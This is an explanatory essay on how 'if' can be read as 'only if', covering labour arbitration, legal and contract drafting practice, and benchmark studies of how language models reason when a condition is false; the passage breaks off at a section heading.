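Arbitrators generally agree that a party should not win in arbitration what it failed to win in negotiation. This creates a risk for anyone who tries to make a condition clearer. Suppose a union believes that "if" in its contract already means "only if", proposes adding the word "only", and then withdraws the proposal to get a deal. The employer can later cite the withdrawal as evidence that the union knew it did not have that protection. Jacobs warns that calling the proposal a clarification may not help. St. Antoine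 allows an exception if the arbitrator finds that the protection was implicit all along, but a cautious negotiator may still prefer to leave the ambiguity alone.

### What they did afterwards

A past practice is a consistent way of handling a recurring situation that both sides have come to accept as the right one. If employees have long had a paid lunch break or time to wash at the end of a shift, most arbitrators will not let the employer withdraw it during the life of the agreement, even if the agreement never mentions it. They are much less willing to protect a long-standing method of production. In a 1993 case, an employer banned the "negative" T-shirts that car workers customarily wore in the plant, and the arbitrator held that the employer had to negotiate the ban unless conditions had changed significantly.

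Repeating a practice does not by itself create an obligation. Jacobs writes that if a contract leaves holiday requests to the employer's discretion, granting a thousand of them does not oblige the employer to grant the next. An employer also does not lose a right by leaving it unused for years.

Many agreements contain a "zipper clause", which may declare that the contract expresses the entire agreement between the parties. Some arbitrators hold that an established practice remains in force despite such a clause, unless the clause specifically overrides that practice. Drafters who want to end an unwritten practice are therefore safer naming it than relying on a general statement that the document is complete.

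### How far published awards can be trusted as a sample

Published awards, like the court decisions, cannot show how often arbitrators treat silence as a "no", or whether unions or employers benefit more often. St. Antoine notes that many veteran arbitrators rarely publish their decisions, and that the press prefers bizarre cases to routine ones. Jacobs chose his examples to illustrate principles, and many come from his own awards. Grievances that the two sides settle produce no award. Published awards are also a weak basis for predicting the next case, because an award generally does not bind later arbitrators, and the losing side can try to rewrite the clause when the agreement expires.

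## How legal drafters keep "if" and "only if" apart

Anyone who rewrites a disputed condition has to decide whether it should be the only one that leads to the result. In 1957 Layman Allen, then a research fellow at Yale Law School, argued that drafters often overlook this choice. Statutes commonly provide that consequence Q follows from fact P without specifying whether other facts could also lead to Q. Courts resolve the question both ways, so Allen proposed a notation to remind drafters to choose.

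The drafter splits the provision into numbered parts, with the conditions above a horizontal line and the result below it in capitals. A single line marks a plain conditional, which allows the result to follow in other ways too, while a double line marks a biconditional ("if and only if"). A drafter who wants to let the courts choose between the two readings can keep the ordinary words "if P then Q", so that any ambiguity is deliberate.

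Allen tried this on section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American model law. The section lets a seller rescind (cancel) a sale by giving the buyer notice. The buyer must not yet have the goods, and must have backed out, shown that he cannot perform, or seriously breached the contract. If notice is just one way to rescind, the provision looks like this:

```
 1. The buyer does not yet have the goods
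&2. The buyer has backed out, cannot perform or is in serious breach
&3. The seller gives the buyer notice
    ────────────────────────────
 4. THE SELLER MAY RESCIND
```

If a seller in that position can rescind only by giving notice, it looks like this:

```
 1. The buyer does not yet have the goods
&2. The buyer has backed out, cannot perform or is in serious breach
    ────────────────────────────
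 3.     1. The seller gives the buyer notice
           ════════════════════════════
        2. THE SELLER MAY RESCIND
```

The same choice arises for the conditions about the goods and the buyer. The failure of each of the three conditions may, on its own, either rule out rescission or leave the question open, so the sentence has eight possible readings (2 × 2 × 2). Allen preferred the version with a single line, partly because section 61 of the Act gives sellers another way to rescind.

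The single line states the implied reading outright, but readers still have to look elsewhere to learn what happens to a seller who gives no notice. They also have to know that a second line changes the law.

Even an expert can accidentally leave it unclear whether "if" means "if and only if". Jerome Hall, an authority on criminal law, proposed that people commit no crime if mental disease leaves them unable to understand what they are doing and control their conduct. Allen thought Hall probably meant "if and only if", but Hall wrote only "if".

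### From lines to defined words

Allen later replaced the lines with indented "if" and "then" clauses, a style he called normalised drafting. Allen and Engholm (1980), in *The Need for Clear Structure in 'Plain Language' Legal Drafting*, applied it to a health insurance bill that Senator Edward Kennedy had introduced. The bill covered psychiatric care for outpatients "only if" it was active treatment or prevention, and then "only" if it came from certain providers, with an allowance of twenty consultations from anyone else. The literal wording never promises to cover the care that qualifies, but their rewrite makes each result explicit:

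- If the care is active and comes from a listed provider, the insurance covers it.
- If the care is active and comes from anyone else, the insurance covers up to twenty consultations.
- If neither set of conditions holds, the insurance does not cover the care.

The last line is a completeness statement. Like "only if", it excludes other care, but it applies to the whole set of conditions, so readers don't have to work out how two separate "only" clauses combine.

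A reader may still take "if" to mean "only if" in a normalised text. *Controlling Inadvertent Ambiguity in the Logical Structure of Legal Drafting* (Allen and Saxon, 1994) addresses this by defining 35 structural terms, which are printed in capitals wherever they have their defined meaning. "IF a THEN b" means that b holds when a does, and that when a is false, "nothing is being said" about b. A drafter who wants to specify what follows when a is false can write "IF a THEN b BUT OTHERWISE c", or "b IF AND ONLY IF a".

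They illustrated the need for such terms with a company by-law under which a director "shall not vote" for officers "unless" present at the meeting. The by-law might only bar absent directors from voting, or it might also require those who attend to vote. "Shall not" is ambiguous too, because an absent director's vote might break the rule but still count, or it might have no effect. Most boards presumably want directors who attend to have a choice. In the defined language, the rule would be "IF a director is absent, THEN the director MUST NOT vote, BUT OTHERWISE the director MAY BUT NEED NOT vote."

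The capitals help only people who know the definitions exist. A director who skips the definitions will read "IF" as an ordinary "if" and may infer whatever they usually would from it.

### Asking what happens "else"

Waddington (2021), who drafts legislation for the island of Jersey, calls Allen's system "quirky" in *Symbolic Logic as a Useful Tool for Legislative Counsel* but recommends a similar check. He suggests that drafters routinely ask whether they mean "if and only if" or "if, but not only if". He compares statutes with computer programs, which often have the form "if A, then B, else C". Statutes usually have no "else", often because the drafter wants existing law to govern the remaining cases. For example, a law requiring a meal break for employees who work more than seven hours does not normally cancel a contract that gives a break to someone who works six hours.

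In other cases the missing "else" makes the law ambiguous. Suppose a farmer must clean a pig pen if an inspector serves a hygiene notice, and another provision requires farmers to keep all animal pens clean. The notice might make it a more serious offence to leave the pen dirty, or pig pens might be an exception to the general duty, so that farmers need to clean them only after a notice. The "if" fits both readings, so the drafter has to make clear which one applies.

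Drafters face the same choice when they write definitions. If "ship" *means* a large boat, then something is a ship if and only if it is a large boat. If "ship" *includes* a kayak, then a kayak is a ship, but other things are too.

Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office reminds drafters that "the negation of 'must' is 'need not', rather than 'must not'". A drafter who wants to forbid an act when the condition for a duty isn't met therefore has to add a separate prohibition.

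The office includes these points in its training. Its outline, *Guidance & training for drafters*, has drafters consider whether readers will know the intended result when an "if" condition is not met. In *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), a report to a committee of the island's parliament, the office goes further and lists "always ensuring it is clear what should happen if conditions are not met" among its improvements. The office also offers a free online tool that maps the conditions in a provision. The drafter marks each condition as met or not, and the map shows whether the legal effect applies.

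Such a map helps find mistakes within a provision, but it can mislead anyone who takes it for the whole law. For a farmer who has received no notice, a map of the notice provision would show no duty to clean the pen, even if the general provision imposes one.

### "Shall not … unless" and "may … only if"

Contract drafters face a similar choice when one party needs the other's consent. Ken Adams, who wrote *A Manual of Style for Contract Drafting*, compared "Acme shall not sell the Shares unless Widgetco consents" with "Acme may sell the Shares only if Widgetco consents."

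Adams at first preferred "shall not … unless" because Adams thought it avoided an uncertainty in "may … only if". *"Shall Not … Unless" Versus "May … Only If"* (Adams, 2014) withdrew that argument four months later. Read literally, a clause saying that Acme shall not sell unless Widgetco consents leaves open whether Acme may sell or must sell once Widgetco consents. A clause saying that Acme may sell only if Widgetco consents gives Acme discretion only when Widgetco consents, which leaves open whether Acme must not sell or must sell without consent. Nobody would expect a duty to sell in either case, and Adams had earlier called the chance of such a problem infinitesimal.

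Adams would still close the gap with a ban on selling followed by "but it may sell the Shares if Widgetco consents". The ban covers every case except the one in which Widgetco consents, and the permission covers that one. His clause therefore states the rule that applies when the condition is false, which the judges in *Marx* had to look for outside the provision. For drafters who don't want the extra words, he recommends "shall not … unless", since people can generally do whatever a contract doesn't restrict, and the prohibition is what changes their position.

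One reader warned that a contract giving you the right to go to the movies from Monday to Saturday suggests that you can't go on Sunday. This is similar to the parking notice example.

Readers may also assume that meeting an "only if" condition is enough. In *A Condition Might Not Be the Only Condition*, Adams imagines a party that admits guests only if they wear a red carnation and a top hat. A guest wearing only those two items would probably not get in. Similarly, a contract may make an invoice valid only if it arrives within 60 days of the work, but an invoice for three times the agreed price is still invalid even if it arrives on time.

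### Four devices and how they misfire

The sample clauses below extend Waddington's farm example to show what four common devices do.

| Device | Sample clause | Inference it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| "Only if" | An inspector may enter a barn only if the farmer consents. | The inspector may also enter for other reasons. |
| "Otherwise" clause | If an inspector serves a notice, the farmer must clean the pen within a day. Otherwise, the farmer need not clean it. | The farmer may have to clean the pen without a notice, or must not clean it. |
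| "Including but not limited to" | An inspector may serve a notice about any health risk, including but not limited to rats and standing water. | Other health risks do not count. |
| "Nothing in this section limits" | Nothing in this section limits the farmer's duty to keep animal pens clean. | A farmer who has no notice may leave the pen dirty. |

"Only if" can exclude cases the drafter would have wanted to allow. Under the sample clause, an inspector who sees smoke coming from a barn may not go in while the farmer is away.

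An "otherwise" clause requires the drafter to know the right answer for every remaining case. The sample clause conflicts with any general duty to keep pens clean. "Otherwise, the general duty applies" would preserve that duty, but if no such duty exists, it leaves the remaining cases unresolved. The risk of a wrong answer grows with the number of conditions. If the rule begins "If an inspector serves a notice and the pen holds pigs", "otherwise" also covers a sheep pen for which the inspector has served a notice, so the farmer need not clean that pen either.

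"Including but not limited to" extends a list less than it appears to, because courts and arbitrators often confine general words to things that resemble the listed examples, as Jacobs warned about "other serious offences". If the clause lists rats and standing water, a farmer could argue that loud machinery is not the kind of health risk it covers. The phrase may also extend a list further than the drafter intended, giving inspectors power over many other health risks when the drafter wanted them to act only on rats and standing water.

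The last device is a saving clause, which preserves a rule that readers might otherwise think the new provision displaces. If the section on pig pens has a saving clause and a similar section on sheep pens does not, a sheep farmer can argue that the second section limits the general duty, since the drafter evidently knew how to preserve it. Similarly, if a drafter attaches "including but not limited to" to one list and not to the next, a reader can argue that the second list is exhaustive.

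Naming the rule to preserve can also suggest that other rules are not preserved. If the clause names only the duty to keep pens clean, a farmer might argue that the section overrides the duty to provide fresh water, much as the Labor Board argued from the single cross-reference in *SW General*. One saving clause for the whole law avoids both problems, but then the drafter has to write an exception wherever a section should displace another rule.

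### What congressional drafters assume

These devices work best when drafters and readers agree on how to read a list or condition that doesn't say whether it is exclusive. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, by Gluck and Bressman, examined the drafters' side through a survey of 137 congressional staff members from both parties, both chambers and several committees in 2011 and 2012. The survey asked about the idea behind *expressio unius* before asking about the maxim by name.

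About 33% of the staff members said that listing specific terms always or often means the law excludes others. Another 5% treated lists as exclusive unless the wording indicates otherwise, while 10% said that listing terms rarely or never excludes others. Most of the rest said they mark open lists, usually with "including" or a general phrase at the end. Gluck and Bressman count those answers as support for the maxim, which is reasonable because someone who marks open lists presumably regards unmarked ones as closed. But this habit is weaker evidence about any particular list, since the drafter may have forgotten to mark it.

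Some staff members had the same worry. Of the 13% who chose none of the answers offered, nearly all commented that drafters are often sloppy, that "lists are dangerous", or that drafters sometimes forget what making exceptions in one part of a statute but not another implies.

*Expressio unius* was one of the canons that staff members most often recognised by name, yet most of them said they did not use it. Several said they knew no Latin. The idea itself was among those they reported using most, although courts apply it less consistently than most other canons about wording. Asking only about the Latin name would therefore have understated the idea's influence.

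Their answers about redundancy give courts a reason for caution. In *Marx*, Sotomayor relied on the canon against redundant words. Of the staff members, 62% knew this canon by name, but 18% said that it rarely applies and 45% that it only sometimes does. Staff members repeat themselves to make sure they have covered everything, or because a senator or lobbyist wants to see a particular word. One statute already covered "medical service providers", but its drafters had to add "hospitals" to satisfy interested groups. A court might conclude that "medical service providers" in another section does not include hospitals, which is probably the opposite of what those groups wanted.

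The survey was about lists, so it does not show whether drafters intend a single "if" to be exclusive. It also relies on staff members' descriptions of their own work rather than on comparisons with statutes they had drafted.

### Do the devices prevent disputes?

Allen thought his notation would probably prevent some lawsuits, but he offered examples rather than a count. The closest thing to a test is an experiment Allen and Engholm ran on a New York law requiring plain language in consumer contracts. Lawyers, law students and lay people took part. Half of each group used the law's existing wording, and half used a normalised version that spelled out eighteen connections between sentences which readers would otherwise have had to work out. For each of ten questions, participants read a set of conditions and had to identify which results followed when all of them held.

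In partial results from 89 people, those given the normalised version were about 80% more accurate and took about as long. In earlier comparisons using parts of the federal tax code, law students were about 30% more accurate and 20% faster with normalised versions.

Some of the improvement on the New York law may have come from practice. Before answering the questions, people who received the normalised version worked through a memorandum that explained the format and included exercises. The others saw the memorandum only afterwards. The questions concerned conditions that were true. The results therefore suggest that clearer structure helps people find the consequences of a rule, but they do not show that it stops people from drawing the wrong conclusion when a condition is false.

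The normalised version even created a new problem of that kind. Under the original law, breaking the plain-language rules does not make a contract void. The normalised version makes this protection depend on several conditions, one of which is that the business did not try in good faith to comply. Read literally, it doesn't settle whether the contract is still valid if the business did try. Someone who drew the negative inference would conclude that a business puts its contract at risk by trying to comply.

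Evidence about actual disputes is much harder to find. Adams and Waddington argue from the possible meanings of sentences, which can show that a clause is ambiguous but not how often people will dispute it. Comparing the number of grievances under a collective agreement before and after the parties add "only" or an "otherwise" clause could mislead. Parties often make such a change because they have just had a dispute over the wording, and disputes might then become less frequent even if the new words made no difference.

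## What language models conclude when the condition is false

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on text by people who often mean "only if" when they write "if", and on logic textbooks that call the negative inference a fallacy. Researchers have tested which influence is stronger by giving models the kinds of problems that psychologists give people. A model can look strictly literal in one test and not in another, but much of this apparent conflict probably comes from differences in the tests' wording and in which answers count as correct.

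### The lawn and the pizza

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models and 313 people the same short problems in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one, Mary said that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50, but nobody has mowed it. The question is "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?" In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza in the oven.

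The lawn sentence is an ordinary conditional. The pizza sentence is a biscuit conditional, whose second half normally holds whether or not the condition is true. When the condition was false, people typing their own answers said "no" to more than 88% of the ordinary problems and "yes" to 57% of the biscuit ones. Evcen and Barner had found similar rates using pictures.

Morosi and colleagues sorted most of the models into two groups by inspecting their answers:

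- **Literal (12 models):** GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-oss 120b, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-v3.1, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro and Virtuoso Large. These models generally did not treat a false condition as settling whether the consequent was true.
- **Biconditional (8 models):** Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 and Nemotron Nano. These models seemed to read both kinds of sentence as "if and only if".

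Three of the other five models gave mixed answers. Falcon 7B tended to answer "yes" to everything, and DistilBERT, a small older model, scored zero.

For each kind of problem, each model answered 36 in which the condition was false, nine in each language. The table compares people with three of the models.

| | Said "no" to ordinary conditionals | Said "yes" to biscuit conditionals |
|---|---|---|
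| People | Over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97% (35 of 36) | 17% (6 of 36) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% (4 of 36) | 3% (1 of 36) |
| Falcon 7B | 6% (2 of 36) | 47% (17 of 36) |

### What counts as a correct answer

Morosi and colleagues counted "no" as correct for the question about Paul's money and "yes" as correct for the one about the pizza, because they expected people to understand the sentences that way. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 5 of its 72 answers right. Someone who read the sentences strictly literally would have scored no better, because neither sentence specifies what happens when its condition is false, and the literal answer, "can't tell", earned no points.

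The score therefore measures agreement with the expected interpretation, so a low score doesn't show that a model reasons badly. It is also an imperfect measure of how closely a model resembles people, because a model that always gave the expected answers would score 100% on the biscuit problems, where people scored 57%.

A large difference between a model's scores on ordinary and biscuit conditionals does not by itself show that the model distinguishes them, because the two kinds of problem have opposite correct answers. A model that answered "no" to every question would score 1 on the ordinary problems and 0 on the biscuit ones, and Llama 3.3 came close to doing this. Yet Morosi and colleagues describe GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast as strongly distinguishing the two kinds because their scores on them differed by more than 0.6.

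It is also unclear whether the eight models in the biconditional group read "if" as "if and only if", because "no" could mean only that Mary's words don't establish the answer. A literal reader who used "no" this way would answer "no" about both the money and the pizza, as a biconditional reader would.

The same ambiguity affects the human results. A person might say "yes" about the pizza because Mary seems to be reporting that it exists, and "no" about the money because nothing shows that Paul got it. The ambiguity is less of a problem with people because they could type "can't tell", and the researchers had a category for that answer.

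For models, the paper describes only two categories, true and false. But Gemini 2.5 Pro probably said in most cases that the answer was undetermined, and earned no points for those answers. If it had answered only yes or no, its scores would mean that it nearly always said that Paul had the money and that there was no pizza, which is much less likely.

### Which models read "if" literally?

Morosi and colleagues tested whether three features of a model predicted its accuracy:

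- whether the developer keeps the model closed or lets others download it
- whether the model uses its whole network for each piece of text ("dense") or only selected parts ("mixture of experts")
- whether the developer trained it to reason step by step before answering

Average accuracy did not differ significantly between closed and open models (0.668 and 0.626), between dense models and mixtures of experts (0.636 and 0.664), or between reasoning and non-reasoning models (0.648 and 0.638).

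The features may still affect how a model reads "if", despite these averages. The averages include control problems, in which the condition was true and both readings gave the same answer. They also include very weak models, such as DistilBERT, which lower the average for open models.

The averages hide differences between types of model. The literal group included 8 of the 11 closed models and 4 of the 14 open ones. It also included 10 of the 15 models that Morosi and colleagues classify as reasoning models or hybrids, and 2 of the other 10. This comparison was made after the fact with few models, and the closed models also tend to be large and trained to reason, so it can't show which feature matters. Still, it suggests that how a model reads a conditional is less arbitrary than the accuracy results imply.

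Morosi and colleagues attribute the literal answers to a "decontextualization bias", a tendency to favour the literal meaning of a sentence over what the context suggests. This reasonably describes the pizza answers, since most people can tell that John's appetite has no effect on what is in the oven. It is less convincing for the lawn answers, because the problem doesn't mention whether Paul could have earned €50 in another way. A model that says it can't tell is therefore not ignoring anything in the text.

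Other research suggests that models do take some account of how the two halves of a conditional are connected. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) found that four models rated "if" sentences as more acceptable when the condition supported the consequent. The study did not test what the models conclude when the condition is false.

Average accuracy varied little with the language of the problem, from 0.639 in English to 0.652 in Catalan, although some models replied to Catalan questions in Spanish or English. All four languages tested are European, so the pattern may not extend to others. The tests took place in October and November 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

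### Asking what follows

Most other tests treat the literal answer as correct. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) gave 29 models problems such as whether we can infer that Sue was not at the wedding, given that she was there if Mary was, and that Mary was not there. They also tested the negative inference directly, by asking whether "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" implies "If Mary was not at the wedding, then Sue was not at the wedding." They repeated the problems with made-up words, such as a "flugel" that was "blimmed" or "zargled", to check that models were not relying on knowledge of the subject.

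On a wider set of problems, which also covered "or", "must" and "might", Llama 3.1 405B did best, answering 89.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Asking models to reason step by step usually helped, and raised GPT-4o's score from about 80% to 89%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Morosi and colleagues say that the literal group of models follows the truth table for "if" found in logic textbooks, on which "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Holliday and colleagues point out that almost all specialists reject this as an account of ordinary "if". On that account, "No student will fail if she studies hard" would imply that every student will study hard.

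The models they tested mostly did not follow the textbook account either. For example, the models tended to reject the step from "If the match is struck, it will light" to "If the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light", even though that step is valid under the truth table. So it is safer to say that the literal group took a false condition to leave the question open, which is consistent with both the textbook account and von Fintel's account of "if".

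*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (Wang and Shi, 2025) reports separate rates for the two fallacies and compares models with people. One test sentence is "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book." Someone who denies the antecedent learns that Jane is watching a show and concludes that John isn't reading. The table gives results for people and four of the twelve models. The last column shows how often they rejected modus tollens, a valid inference.

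| | Denied the antecedent | Affirmed the consequent | Rejected modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 78% | 37% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21% | 34% | 49% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 19% | 35% | 98% |

People committed the fallacies about as often as in the psychological studies, and all twelve models committed each fallacy less often than people did. The last column shows why a low rate of fallacies doesn't establish that a model reasons well. Mixtral seldom denied the antecedent, but it also rejected nearly every instance of modus tollens, so it may just have tended to answer "no". The result for o1 is more impressive because it avoided both fallacies while accepting most of the valid inferences.

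The comparison between models is rough because Wang and Shi did not measure them all the same way. For o1 and Gemini, they counted answers to a sample of 2,000 questions. For Llama, Mixtral and the other open models, they measured the probability each model assigned to "yes" and "no". The rates also combine plain sentences with versions about what is certain or possible, and every "if" clause is negative, which may have made the problems harder to follow.

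### Do stronger models make more human mistakes?

If models learned the negative inference from people, more capable models might draw it more often. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) seems to support this. It tested 38 models on 383 problems generated from a psychological theory, which predicts that people will get them wrong. Each problem asked what, if anything, followed from a set of statements. On average, the models gave logically correct answers only 40.6% of the time.

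Models that users rated more highly on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, were not correct more often, but a larger share of their mistakes were ones the theory predicts people will make. The correlation between a model's rating and this share was moderate (0.36).

This result does not show that stronger models are more likely to read "if" as "only if". Richardson and colleagues built their problems from templates in which every conditional argument is valid, and their main example of a fallacy concerns "or". A typical mistake is to hear that someone is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, learn that she is quiet, and conclude that she is clever. She could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever.

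If anything, the evidence about conditionals suggests the opposite. OpenAI's o1 never denied the antecedent in Wang and Shi's sample, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all in Morosi and colleagues' literal group.

### Conclusions about obligations

Conditionals can state rules as well as promises about money or facts about weddings. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on problems about what people must do. In one, you must have a driving licence if you want to drive a car, and you don't want to drive. The model has to decide whether it follows that you are not obliged to have a licence.

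The rule leaves open whether people who don't drive might need a licence for another reason, such as a job at a courier firm that requires one for all staff. Most readers would agree that people who don't drive don't need a licence, but they would be relying on their knowledge of the law. Ozeki and colleagues therefore count "it follows" as a mistake. Both Llama models made this mistake, even after seeing worked examples, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 did not.

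The full set has 480 problems, half with valid arguments and half with one of the two fallacies. Some rules use "if", and others use "all", as in "All first-year students must submit assignments." The content may fit common sense, contradict it or consist of nonsense words. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Correct: fits common sense | Correct: contradicts it | Correct: nonsense | Fallacies accepted |
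|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 79% | 73% | 33% |
| Phi-4 | 79% | 69% | 79% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 66% | 68% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 71% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 67% | 41% | 74% |

The last column combines the two fallacies because the published rates for each one are unreliable. In every row, the two rates are identical, and they don't add up to the published totals. The combined rate is each model's total minus its correct answers on the valid problems. Ozeki and colleagues write that the models did worse at denying the antecedent than at affirming the consequent, so the rate for denying the antecedent alone is probably higher than the combined rate.

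When the prompt included one worked example of each type of argument, the share of fallacies GPT-4o accepted fell from 33% to about 10%. One of the examples showed that a rule about first-year students does not determine whether Bob, who isn't one, has to submit a paper. The same examples lowered the overall accuracy of Phi-4 from 76% to 67% and of Llama 3.1 8B from 56% to 47%, so they are not a reliable remedy.

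### From "not required" to "forbidden"

Every fallacious conclusion about an unmet condition in this benchmark has the form "not obligatory" rather than "forbidden". The problems therefore test only whether a model infers from a conditional duty that there is no duty when the condition is unmet. None uses a conditional permission, where inferring "forbidden" seems most natural.

A separate part of the benchmark tests the step from "not required" to "forbidden", but without any "if". One example is the inference from "You are not required to use the internet" to "You are not allowed to use the internet." GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 rejected this kind of inference all 60 times. Llama 3.1 8B accepted it 45% of the time.

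Some models did worse when the premise was a permission not to act. On questions such as whether "You are allowed not to drive a car" implies "You must not drive a car", the two GPT models still made no mistakes, but Phi-4 accepted the inference in a third of cases, Llama 3.3 in 30% and Llama 3.1 8B in just over half. "You are not required to drive" means the same as "You are allowed not to drive", so someone writing rules for these models would be safer with the first wording.

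Some apparent mistakes about obligations may be reasonable answers to badly worded problems. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted only 57% of the inferences from "must" to "may". It rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health", which Ozeki and colleagues count as valid because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. But "can choose to" suggests that you could also choose not to, which was the reason GPT-4o gave.

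*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used the card-selection task from the drinking-age experiment, and its results suggest that models also do better with rules about conduct than with other conditionals. Their errors fit a tendency to pick the cards the rule mentions. For the drinking rule, that would mean checking only the beer drinker and the 22-year-old, whereas a biconditional reading requires checking all four cards. Such errors are therefore not evidence that a model reads "if" as "only if".

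### Why the tests disagree

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were in opposite groups in Morosi and colleagues' study, but they accepted similar shares of the fallacies about obligations (33% and 37%). Llama 3.3 gave the apparently biconditional answer about unmet conditions in 97% of the ordinary problems, but accepted only 39% of the fallacies about obligations. Differences between the questions make these results less surprising.

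| Study | Question when the condition is false | Literal answer | Biconditional answer | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morosi and colleagues | Is it true that Paul got the money? | "Can't tell", or perhaps "no" | "No" | "No" |
| Holliday and colleagues; Wang and Shi | Can we infer that Y is false? | "No" | "Yes" | "No" |
| Ozeki and colleagues | Does it follow that Y is not obligatory? | "It doesn't follow" | "It follows" | "It doesn't follow" |

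Suppose a model answers "no" whenever the text doesn't establish something. It would seem to read "if" as "if and only if" when asked whether Paul got any money, but to read it literally when asked whether we can infer that he got nothing, even though its understanding of "if" would be the same in both cases.

Smaller changes in wording can matter too. Holliday and colleagues found that replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" made little difference, but asking whether an argument was "logically valid" made some models accept fewer fallacies. It also made some accept fewer valid arguments. The researchers suggest that the phrase may make the models' answers more like texts on formal logic.

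The conflict may come from differences between the sentences as well as from the wording of the questions. Mary's sentence about the lawn describes a reward from someone who may know every way to earn it, while the problems about weddings and licences have no identified speaker. People therefore have better reason to infer "only if" from Mary's sentence, and models may respond to the same difference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same models the same sentences with both kinds of question and offering "can't tell" as an answer.

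Even that experiment would measure only how models judge statements. A company might instruct its customer-service model, "If the customer asks for a refund, link to the refund policy." When a customer asks about delivery instead, a model that correctly says the instruction doesn't forbid the link might still leave it out, either because it reads "if" as "only if" or because the link wouldn't help. None of these studies tested what models do with such an instruction.

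## What models do when an instruction's condition is not met

When an instruction says "if X, do Y" and X is false, a model can make two opposite mistakes. It can do Y when the writer meant to rule it out, or it can leave Y undone when the writer meant to leave the choice open, as the customer-service model would by withholding a useful link. Researchers have mostly measured the first mistake. They have also measured how well models recognise when silence means "no", a skill that helps them avoid both mistakes.

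### Telling models what silence means

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested that skill by stating in each prompt how to treat missing information. In one scenario, a model learns that a software service may deploy to production if it has passed its unit tests (checks on small parts of its code) and has deployment approval. The model also learns that Service F has passed its unit tests, but not whether it has approval. It has to answer whether "Service F may deploy to production" is true, false or unknown.

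The facts and the rule are the same in all three versions of the prompt, but the correct answer depends on what the prompt declares complete:

- **Open:** The information is not complete on any subject. The answer is "unknown".
- **Closed:** The information is complete on every subject. The answer is "false".
- **Partly closed:** The information is complete only on the subjects listed. The list includes deployment approvals and permissions to deploy, so the answer is "false".

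The rule about Service F is a conditional permission, so "unknown" corresponds to the silent reading and "false" to the forbidden reading. The declaration about permissions to deploy justifies "false." If the prompt declared only the approvals complete, the model could conclude that Service F has no approval. Concluding that it may not deploy would be denying the antecedent, since some other rule might still let it deploy. The answer key avoids this error because it bases every "false" about missing information on a declaration, not on a rule whose condition is unmet.

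Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios in eight fields, including hospital access and library services, with three versions of each, for a total of 960 questions. In 192 scenarios the correct answer depends on the declaration. In the other 128 the prompt settles the answer, so it is the same in all three versions. These easier scenarios can hide a serious weakness, because a program that always treated silence the same way would get 70% of the questions right without getting all three versions right in any of those 192 scenarios.

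The table shows the results for six models. The last two columns come from variants of the test described below.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | All three versions correct, where the reading matters | Asked for information instead of refusing | Took an incomplete source's silence as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 23% | 0% |
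| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 21% | 30% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 28% | 39% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 46% | 3% |

The partly closed version caused most of the difficulty. When the list covered the subject of the question, so a missing entry meant "false", DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 62% of the time, Mistral Medium 57% and Llama 4 Scout 5%. The typical mistake was to answer "unknown". When the list did not cover the subject, "unknown" was correct, and four of the six models were right every time. The other two, Mistral Small (31%) and Llama 4 Scout (52%), often got these questions wrong.

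So the models more often missed a prohibition than invented one. They tended not to answer "no" even when the prompt included the rule that silence meant "no".

Llama 4 Scout's result is surprising because Morosi and colleagues had placed it among the models that seemed to read "if" as "if and only if". Such a model should have readily answered "false" about Service F. This supports the suspicion that some of the "no" answers about Paul's €50 meant only that Mary's words did not settle the matter. ClosureBench explicitly offered "unknown" as an answer, and Scout may simply have chosen it.

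These results are narrow in scope. A script generated the questions from templates, and the prompts explain the three readings in formal language that few real instructions contain. The six models come from three developers, and none is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Every prompt also specifies how to treat silence, so the test does not show what a model assumes without that guidance.

### From answers to actions

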